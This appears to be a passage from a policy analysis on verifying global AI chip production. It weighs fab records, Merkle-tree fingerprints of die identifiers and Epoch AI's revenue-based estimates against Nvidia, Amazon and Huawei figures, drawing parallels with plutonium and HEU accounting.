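Packaging output can also be checked against memory makers' sales. An H100 uses five working stacks of HBM, and only three firms make this memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If they had delivered 2.5 million stacks for H100s, packagers could have completed at most 500,000 chips. A false account would have to match the wafer records, the packaging records and the memory makers' sales. The check would be inexact, because the packager could hold unused stacks or fit them to a different product.

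The table applies the four tests that graphite passes. In the second column, "yes" means the evidence varies with the fab's output of AI chips and not with its other work.

| Evidence | Lasts for the plant's life | Specific to AI chips | Hard to alter | Tied to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot histories | depends on the fab | yes, if product codes are honest | no | yes, a direct count |
| Photomask use | until the fab retires the mask | yes | no | yes, close to one exposure per large die |
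| Exposure counts | unknown | no | partly, if the supplier has a copy | yes, for wafers |
| Wafer and gas purchases | some years | no | partly, through suppliers' accounts | upper limit only |
| Electricity and emissions | some years | no | partly | weakly |
| Chamber films | no, hours to weeks | no | no, routine cleaning removes them | untested |
| Test and packaging records | five years at Amkor | yes | partly, if several firms have copies | yes, a direct count |

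No candidate trace passes all four tests. The records most specific to AI chips are files their owner can edit, and the only physical trace inside the plant disappears within weeks. Chip accounting therefore needs documents, the kind of evidence Fetter wanted to check against physical traces. The practical problem is how to stop anyone from changing those documents later.

### Fixing the record with a fingerprint

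nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* argues that a nearly complete count of AI chips already exists and that TSMC should protect it now. Under a 2013 industry standard, a tester can burn an identifier into each die during wafer test, before the die leaves the fab. The identifier typically contains the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates on the wafer. Inspectors can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

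The identifier is hard to change because the tester writes it by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. An attacker could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but replacing it with a chosen one would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam. Laboratories can often tell when someone has reopened a package. nacicankaya also expects traces of the acid used to open it to remain, but concedes that no published work has demonstrated this for tampered chips. Nothing else in the industry comes as close to the graphite's resistance to tampering. But the identifier is in the chip, not the plant, so an inspector learns nothing from a hidden chip.

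The list of identifiers at TSMC is easier to attack. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing process secrets, and investigators found that they had photographed over 1,000 confidential images. An insider with that kind of access might also delete records of chips from a database. Such deletions could help hide smuggling. In December 2025 American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

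The proposed defence is a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short fingerprint. A hash function H turns any input into a short string, and changing the input in any way changes the string unpredictably. For four chips, the calculation is

h₁ = H(ID₁), h₂ = H(ID₂), h₃ = H(ID₃), h₄ = H(ID₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

TSMC would publish only the root. If someone later deleted or altered ID₃, then h₃, h₃₄ and the root would all change, and anyone checking the list could see that it no longer matched the published root. To show that a particular chip is on the list, TSMC would have to reveal only the hashes along its branch, about 20 for a million chips. It could publish a new root for each batch without saying how many chips the batch contained, and show the full list only to inspectors with clearance. Web browsers already rely on public logs of security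 certificates that use the same technique.

The identifiers follow a predictable pattern, so someone who saw a neighbouring hash could try likely lot numbers and coordinates until one matched. To prevent this, each identifier needs a secret random number added to it before hashing.

nacicankaya wants TSMC to do this before any treaty is on the table, because a record that predates a dispute is more believable than one that appears during it. The cost would be close to nothing. But the essay infers that the record exists from industry practice and does not cite any confirmation by TSMC. The idea is also untested, since no chip maker is known to have published such a fingerprint of its production.

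A fingerprint also shows only that the list has not changed since publication. If TSMC had left chips off the list beforehand, the fingerprint would not reveal the omission. nacicankaya replies that someone would have had to make secret chips, and press TSMC to conceal them, before governments had much reason to want secret chips. That is a fair argument for chips made up to now, but a weaker one for chips made after a treaty becomes likely.

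The identifiers themselves help a little with completeness. A record of 24 wafers from a lot of 25, or 50 dies from a wafer with room for 63, has a visible gap that the fab would have to explain with scrap or test results. A missing lot leaves a gap only if lot numbers run in sequence. Inspectors could also check chips they find in use against the list. If 1 percent of the chips they could reach were missing from it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

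1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The weakness of this test is that chips missing from the list would probably be in places where inspectors could not take a sample.

### Confidentiality, cooperation and other fabs

Nobody can read the list from its published root, so an inspector can't use the root until TSMC opens the list. The full list would show how many chips each customer ordered and, with the test results, TSMC's yields. Both are closely guarded commercial secrets. Governments that buy chips for military or intelligence work may object to disclosure even more strongly. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less safe.

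*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes using neutral third parties and privacy-preserving data sharing to check whether someone has tampered with chips during design or manufacture. Counting how many chips a fab made is a different task, but inspectors would need access to the same secretive companies for both. The paper concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry's trade association, SEMI, likewise combines techniques, using signatures and hashes to bind manufacturing data to the finished silicon and independent auditors for validation. The industry is interested in such systems mainly because of counterfeiting and sabotage, and these concerns may make chip makers more willing to adopt them than a treaty would.

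Watching production directly would depend less on the fab's own database. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard for millions of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* nevertheless includes on-site inspections of fabs, to check that they make only authorised designs or stay under a chip limit. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections. The comparison does not consider legal and commercial obstacles.

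TSMC's record would also omit some of the world's AI chips, because other companies make them too. The most important of these for an agreement between the United States and China is SMIC, China's largest chip maker. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole*, SMIC has processed tens of thousands of wafers of the main die for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody could currently build a covert fab capable of making frontier AI chips, so the difficulty is getting access to known fabs rather than finding secret ones.

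Huawei also obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC, SemiAnalysis reports, by ordering through other Chinese companies, including the chip designer Sophgo. TSMC's records presumably had the correct number of wafers but listed them under the wrong customer. An inspector could still have counted those chips from a list of identifiers, but would have started with Sophgo when trying to find them.

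Even counting wafers needs care at SMIC, because a bridge joins two of its fabs and an automated overhead track on it can carry wafers between them. Inspectors would have to treat the two buildings as one plant.

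## How well do outside estimates of AI chip output match what makers disclose?

Chip makers have not opened their production records to inspectors, so outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips exist. The research organisation Epoch AI has made unusually detailed estimates. In January 2026 it released a database of AI chip sales that put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The database now covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon.

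Makers publish their revenue more often than the number of chips they sold, so outside estimates start from revenue, much as von Hippel and colleagues started from reactor heat. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the factor used to convert revenue into chip counts.

### From revenue to chips

For each Nvidia model in each quarter, the calculation is

number of chips = computing revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

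Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. It came to about $263.5 billion between February 2022 and October 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware made up 95 to 99 percent of it. The shares come mostly from Nvidia's comments to investors. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips, the generation that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200). At $37,000 each, near the middle of the assumed range for the main Blackwell model,

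$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 300,000 chips

At the ends of the range, $33,000 and $42,000, the answer would be about 330,000 or 260,000.

Price is the hardest term to estimate, because Nvidia negotiates with its customers and publishes no price list. Analysts' figures for the H100 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Some covered whole servers, and one cost breakdown found that a server with eight H100s cost 38 percent more than the chips alone. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but other companies assemble most of them, so only part of that premium reaches its revenue.

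### Packages or dies?

Nvidia has made one disclosure that can test these estimates. On 28 October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, and 4 million Hoppers over that generation's whole life, excluding China. According to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he also explained that each Blackwell package contains two GPUs, so he was counting dies. Customers buy Blackwells by the package, which makes the comparable figure 3 million. The Hopper figure needs no adjustment because each Hopper has a single die.

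News coverage can omit the distinction between dies and packages. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported six million Blackwell GPUs without mentioning dies, and gave Hopper shipments as four billion. A reader who compared the six million figure with an estimate counted in packages would wrongly conclude that the estimate had missed more than half of the Blackwell GPUs.

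Nvidia has also changed what it counts as a GPU more than once. A slide by Nvidia (2025) listed 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs for the four largest American cloud companies, with a note that there were two per chip, and SemiAnalysis predicted that the new way of counting would confuse everyone. CRN described the next product as a rack of 144 Rubin GPUs called NVL144, but Nvidia later called the Rubin rack NVL72, apparently going back to counting packages. A declaration of chips would have to define its unit before anyone could check the total.

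### How close the model came

Epoch AI compared its own totals through October 2025 with Huang's figures, leaving out the versions that Nvidia made for China:

| Generation | Model (millions) | Nvidia (millions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 | 4 | 8% high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 | 3 | 15% low |
| Both | 6.84 | 7 | 2% low |

The close agreement in the last row comes from two errors that partly cancel, as the errors for Hanford and Savannah River did in the 1986 plutonium estimate. Rounding by Huang could explain the Hopper gap but not the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million packages would be about 5 million dies, and he said 6 million.

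The comparison uses single figures, but the quarterly estimates behind it have ranges. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates 791,000 Hoppers, with a 90 percent range of 676,000 to 930,000. If every quarter's estimate had the same percentage error, the range for the Hopper total would be about 3.7 to 5.1 million, which includes Nvidia's figure.

Price does not fully explain the Blackwell gap. Even if Nvidia had sold every Blackwell at the bottom of the assumed price ranges, the model would estimate only about 2.9 million. The model may also have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Moving enough revenue to lower the Hopper estimate to 4 million would add about 220,000 Blackwells and close roughly half the gap. Cheaper Blackwell variants could account for some of the rest.

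The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's figure influenced the model. Epoch AI found a mistake in its code that had made 2024 and 2025 prices too high. Correcting it produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Huang also said the 4 million Hoppers had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which at that price would be 5 million chips, a quarter too many. There is no report of a similar adjustment for Blackwell, so its 15 percent gap is a better guide to how large the method's error can be.

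### Wafers, packaging and memory

A second calculation by Epoch AI starts from the parts that go into the chips. It estimates the world supply of three inputs: TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers divided by their price, analysts' figures for TSMC's packaging capacity, and the revenue of the companies that make HBM. It then works out how much of each input the chips required. For wafers,

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

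In 2025 the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced wafers, 87 percent of its packaging capacity and 90 percent of the world's HBM. Packaging and memory use are therefore much better indicators of AI chip output than wafer use.

This is a consistency check rather than a separate count, because the number of chips in the formula comes from the sales database. It would expose an estimate that needed more packaging or memory than existed, but large errors below that limit could go unnoticed. A video at Huang's October talk described 32 Blackwell dies on each packaging wafer, enough for 16 chips. The unassigned 13 percent of packaging capacity in 2025, about 84,000 wafers, could have held another 1.3 million Blackwells if nobody else used it. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from the sales model would have needed only about 29,000 wafers. Analysts'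 estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 differ by 10,000 wafers a month, which over three months would be enough to cover the shortfall.

Other analysts' packaging figures are often close to Epoch AI's. For Nvidia in 2024, JP Morgan estimated 192,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For Google's chips that year, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 and Epoch AI 51,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include other companies' chips. JP Morgan has not published its method, so the two organizations' estimates could share some inputs, as the two groups' estimates of American plutonium did.

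One of Nvidia's losses provided a more useful check. In April 2025, the United States restricted exports of the H20, a slower chip made for China, and Nvidia then wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Companies record stock at what it cost to make, so dividing the write-off by the estimated cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in other reports. This match supports the cost estimates but provides little evidence about the selling prices that the sales model relies on.

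Sales also differ from output because some chips remain unsold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to about a sixth of the Hoppers in the sales model. Sales don't measure a country's holdings either. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the designer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and smuggling can then move the chip to another country.

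### Amazon's Trainium2

In a second case, the first outside estimate was well above the figure the maker disclosed. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centres, at 2.5 million. Epoch AI wrote in a data note that month that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was 79 percent too high. "Landed" could mean either delivered or in use, but that ambiguity is much too small to explain the gap.

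Amazon had not published revenue for the chip, so the estimate started from two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To extrapolate from there, the published version of the model assumes that the two sites held 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2 chips used by Anthropic, the AI company they serve, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range. If the count at the two sites was right, Amazon's figure implies that they held about 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips, close to the most that the assumptions allow.

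### Google, AMD and Cambricon

Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it has. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom, the company that has them made for Google, and estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. The price is another estimate, calculated from the cost of production and Broadcom's profit margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

If the newest TPU costs $5,000 to make, a 50 percent margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65 percent margin gives about $14,300. The same spending would buy 43 percent more chips at the lower price. The model uses a price of $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips. Neither price can be ruled out without a count from Google.

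AMD discloses some revenue for its AI chips but not how many it makes. In the second quarter of 2025 its data-centre business had revenue of $3.24 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that $0.8 to $1.3 billion of that came from AI chips. The model AMD was then selling sold for $10,000 to $20,000, so output could have been anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 chips.

Cambricon discloses more. Its 2025 annual report lists 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold, across all products. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,200 small chips for other devices to get about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Because this estimate is based on the company's count, the count can't be used to check it, but it can be used to check the method of dividing sales by price. Press reports put the chip's price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing Cambricon's 6.48 billion yuan of data-centre sales by 70,000 yuan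 gives about 93,000 chips, 16 percent too few. Large customers probably paid less than the reported prices, and overstating the price in the same way would make a Blackwell estimate too low.

Even if the number of chips is known exactly, the total in H100-equivalents depends on which arithmetic is used to compare them. This database compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic and counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 of an H100. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a 16-bit definition, under which the chip's reported speed would make it 0.35 of an H100.

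Epoch AI's estimates leave out some makers altogether. One is Meta, which disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but that could still be as many as 2 million H100-equivalents out of a total of about 20 million.

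### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is the hardest case because analysts have no published unit count or chip revenue to start from. Epoch AI chooses among other organisations' estimates instead of modelling Huawei's sales itself. Most of the 2024 estimates for Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910B, are close. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein each estimated 450,000, but the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 of the 910C, a newer and faster chip.

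The estimates for 2025 differ far more. The table gives estimates from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department, and the figures Epoch AI adopted. The last column converts every row to H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's rates, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
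| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | none given | about 300,000 | none given | about 230,000 from the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | not separated | not separated | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis estimates only 15 percent more chips than Bernstein but over 40 percent more computing power. The difference comes from how quickly each firm thinks Huawei moved from the 910B to the 910C. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026, but SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had already passed that number in 2025.

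The Commerce Department's figure is low, possibly for a different reason. Huawei had relied on TSMC dies and imported HBM, and the department may have counted only chips that China could make entirely by itself. If so, both totals could be right, the smaller for what Chinese factories can produce and the larger for what Huawei could assemble with its foreign stock. An agreement on past output would need the larger figure, while a forecast of future output would depend more on the smaller one.

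Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed and SemiAnalysis knows the industry better. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing an estimate, but they don't verify it. Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's estimates both fall outside the resulting 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The range accounts for uncertainty about the chips' speed and modest errors in the chosen counts, but not for the possibility that SemiAnalysis is wrong. In its data table, Epoch AI calls the ranges for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled".

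Memory supply provides a little independent evidence. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of HBM, more than a third of the world's supply, did not go into the chips of the four American designers in the component model. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December, just before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI calculates that these cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion if they were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks, which would explain a large part of the $2.65 billion. This shows that China was stockpiling memory, but it barely narrows estimates of Huawei's output, because a 910B uses four stacks and 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million chips, more than all the Ascends in the database for 2024 and 2025 together.

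### How the errors compare with the fissile estimates

The Blackwell gap is larger than the errors of 4 to 9 percent or more in the 1986 estimates of American plutonium production. The first Trainium2 estimate was nearly as far off as the early estimates of British HEU. In both cases, analysts extrapolated from scattered facts because the owner had published no running total. Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four, but there is no official figure to check them against.

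The errors also come from different sources. The amount of plutonium produced per megawatt-day changes little between similar reactors, and von Hippel and colleagues used physics to put the error in that figure at 5 percent. Chip prices, however, change with the market. In the Nvidia model, the average Hopper price falls from about $31,000 in 2023 to under $26,000 in 2025, and the size of that drop can be learned only from sales reports. Both fields also had trouble dividing output between products, because Savannah River's reactors made tritium as well as plutonium and Nvidia's revenue came from two generations of chip at once.

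The 1986 estimates also came out ten years before the American declaration, so they could not have been adjusted to fit it. The Hopper estimate was partly adjusted to fit Nvidia's statement, which makes it more like the 2010 estimate of British HEU production, whose compilers already knew the declared total.

A close match for Nvidia matters for the world total, since its chips account for over 60 percent of the computing power in the database. But the method depends on quarterly revenue and comments on which chips earned it. Huawei provides neither, and Amazon provided neither when its chips were first estimated, so the Nvidia result is almost no help in judging the errors in their estimates. Even for Nvidia, the model and Huang's figure differ by 460,000 Blackwells, several times the 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state might be able to hide, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

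## Where does the comparison between fissile material and AI chips fail?

An error like the one in Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate would stay in a plutonium account permanently, but its share of a chip account's total shrinks each year because the world is adding computing power so quickly.

### Old errors and fast growth

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nearly all the plutonium that states made in the 1950s would still work in a weapon unless they have since used or lost it. AI chips, by contrast, fall behind newer models within a few years. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, and by January 2026 the chip accounted for less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder.

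Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the total ever made grows by a steady factor g each year, it was 1/g of its present size a year ago and 1/g² two years ago. Hence

share made in the last year = 1 − 1/g = 1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 70 percent

share older than two years = 1/g² = 1/3.3² ≈ 9 percent

If analysts are 20 percent wrong about everything older than two years, the total is wrong by 0.2 × 9 ≈ 1.8 percent.

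Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that annual growth in the capacity sold each quarter had slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024. The table compares both rates with that of a state that made the same amount of plutonium every year for 16 years.

| Case | Made in the last year | Older than two years | Effect on the total of a 20% error in the older part |
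|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, growing 3.3 times a year | 70% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Chips, growing 2.5 times a year | 60% | 16% | 3.2% |
| Plutonium, in the sixteenth year of production | 6% | 88% | 17.5% |
| Plutonium, ten years after production stopped | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Growth therefore makes chip accounting easier only when errors are confined to the early years. If analysts assume too high a price every year, the total stays wrong by the same percentage however fast it grows. Errors in recent output also matter far more. With 70 percent of capacity less than a year old, a 15 percent error in the latest year's output would put the total off by about 10 percent.

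The dilution also depends on continued growth. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which would cap chip production. If a cap stopped production altogether, older chips' share of the total would stop shrinking, and past errors would stay in the total as they do for plutonium.

Growth in the world's stock of AI chips makes an old accounting error a smaller share of the total, but it doesn't remove the missing chips. Epoch AI's database lists about 280,000 H100-equivalents sold in 2022, with Google's chips included only for the last quarter. Its ranges for Nvidia's main chip that year extend about 30 percent above the central estimate. If the whole year's figure were off by 30 percent, the error would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.4 percent of a world total of 20 million, but enough for more than 5,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each.

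Whether a hidden stock of old chips matters depends on what governments fear. If they fear that a rival will overtake them, the stock matters less each year as the total grows. A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5 percent of a total of 20 million, and it would be under 0.1 percent after two more years of 2.5-fold annual growth. If they fear that someone will train a model above a fixed level of danger, the same stock matters more each year, because better algorithms reach that level with less computing. Old chips also stay in service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI rents remain in its fleet for several years, because OpenAI mostly signs long contracts.

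### Items and bulk material

A plutonium plant handles solutions, powders and scrap, and every weighing adds an error. Chips are separate items, so measurement error can't explain a gap between the records and the count. If a data centre lists 50,000 chips and inspectors count 49,990, ten chips are missing or someone made a clerical mistake.

A chip with a burned-in identifier can also be traced to its wafer, whereas Sellafield mixed plutonium from different reactors and could no longer tell which reactor had made it. This makes it easier to check losses, which caused so much trouble in the American plutonium accounts. Baker points out that an owner could keep chips while claiming to have melted them down, and suggests that inspectors or cameras watch the destruction. They could read each identifier first, which is far easier than measuring the plutonium in a drum of mixed waste.

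These advantages apply only to chips that inspectors can reach. When analysts don't know who holds the chips, they still have to estimate the number by dividing revenue by price, and the errors in that estimate are as large as any in the plutonium accounts.

### Companies with customers

Governments made plutonium for their own use and classified the quantities, whereas companies sell AI chips, so suppliers, customers, tax offices and customs services all have records of the same chips. Baker lists the concentrated chip supply chain among the main differences, because uranium and nuclear facilities are spread over many more places. Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

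Commercial records make it possible to trace most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's work attributing 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. The paper predicts that further work will trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and uses that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

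Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal a transfer that neither owner declared. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 120,000 chips at $25,000 each. Customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit. Still, outsiders could compare these records, which they cannot do for the classified plutonium exchange between Britain and the United States.

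A government that wanted a secret stock of chips could order its chip makers to stop publishing sales figures, and Huawei already discloses neither chip revenue nor unit counts. Company disclosures are therefore least useful for the producers that a rival would most want to check.

### Physical evidence

In a graphite-moderated reactor, neutrons change the graphite in proportion to the plutonium produced. No known trace in a chip fab is tied as directly to output. Nuclear inspectors can also collect environmental samples, because centrifuges release distinctive uranium particles that laboratories can identify even in samples taken some distance from the plant. Baker sees no obvious analogue for AI.

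Chips can be detected while they run because they draw power and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, proposes using infrared images and electricity data to find undeclared data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would stand out on a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

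The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that power and missed four below it. The limit will also cover more computing over time. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, so after three years a 10-megawatt site could hold

10,000 × 1.6³ ≈ 41,000 H100-equivalents

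This evidence shows where chips are running now, but not how many a fab has made. Chips in a warehouse give off no heat, and an analyst cannot detect them from the power grid. The lack of a physical trace is the most damaging difference between fissile material and AI chips for reconstructing past output.

### Shared production lines

The two kinds of accounting face the same problem when one production line makes several products. Separative work can go into HEU or LEU, neutrons can make plutonium or tritium, and a fab can turn wafers into AI chips or phone processors. If analysts know the other products well, any error in the total falls on the product they care about:

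error in the product ≈ error in the total ÷ the product's share

A 5 percent error in Soviet separative work became an 8 percent error in HEU. The error would grow more for AI chips, which used only about 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025. If the wafers used for AI chips were estimated by subtracting other uses from the total, a 1 percent error in the total would become a 10 percent error in the estimate.

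A fab's owner could hide AI chip production by claiming to have made other chips, just as an enrichment plant's owner could hide HEU production by claiming LEU that it never made. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, or 63 H100s. At a defect rate that leaves 60 percent of H100s working, about 94 percent of the smaller processors would work. A false claim to have made a million phone processors would then account for about 1,660 wafers, enough for about 63,000 working H100s.

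Chip analysts have one advantage because AI chips took 87 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025. An error of 1 percent of total capacity is therefore only about a 1.1 percent error for AI chips. Enrichment has no comparable later step that handles HEU almost exclusively.

### How many missing chips would matter?

The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg gives inspectors a size of loss to look for. No equivalent exists for chips. Only four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set thresholds, and those thresholds differ widely.

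Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². They would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, would ban computing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second and require a licence above 10¹⁷. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both limits ten times higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose only a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations.

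A limit on speed converts directly into chips, at 989 trillion operations per second each. A limit on total operations depends on how long the chips run:

number of chips = total operations ÷ (speed per chip × running time)

A state with half the chips it needs can train for twice as long, but a state that has hidden half the plutonium for a bomb cannot make up the rest by waiting. At full speed, 10²⁵ operations would take 1,300 H100s for 90 days or 320 for a year. Real training runs slower, so it would need more chips or more time. Because time can make up for chips, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips is less strict than it looks. At full speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week and the banned 10²⁴ in two years.

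To detect a shortfall reliably, inspectors need a standard error no larger than the shortfall divided by 3.3. The table applies this to a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Threshold | Size (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total | Standard error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored facilities | 16 | 0.00008% | 5 |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 100 | 0.0005% | 30 |
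| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 1,000 | 0.005% | 300 |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | 0.05% | 3,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 |

Russia is thought to have made 145 tonnes of plutonium, and 8 kg is 0.0055 percent of that. The 1,000-chip threshold is about as small a share of the world's chips, and nobody has estimated Russian plutonium with anything close to that accuracy. Even the loosest threshold requires a standard error of 0.15 percent, a hundredth of the 15 percent gap between Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate and Nvidia's figure. Estimates from revenue cannot meet any of these thresholds, so an agreement would have to count individual chips.

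The accounting must also become more accurate over time. *How to Catch a GPU* expects thresholds to fall as better algorithms make dangerous capabilities possible with less computing. If the world total grew by a factor of 2.5 in a year while the threshold halved, the percentage error inspectors could allow would fall to a fifth of what it was the year before. Estimates of the plutonium in a warhead range from about 4 to 8 kg, but they do not fall every year.

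A shortfall in the accounts also doesn't show whether the missing chips form a hidden cluster. Ten thousand missing chips might be in one building or in ten thousand homes and offices. An agreement that limits clusters would have to decide whether scattered chips count. Training spread over many small sites makes that decision harder, and in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers or checks on each chip's chain of custody to work better against such training than inspections for hidden clusters.

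### The dispute over the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that nuclear models dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, calls the parallel between computing power and uranium "suggestive". Both have peaceful and harmful uses, take large investments to produce, and have a measurable quality, such as enrichment level for uranium or operations per watt for chips.

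Baker makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear verification. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements overcame, though he doesn't claim that chips are like plutonium. Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments might also worry that inspections would expose secrets, but American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under soft covers that hid the design. On cost, Baker compares the IAEA's roughly 2,900 inspections a year with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. If governments refuse a strong system at first, they can begin with a weak one, just as IAEA safeguards began by covering only research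 reactors.

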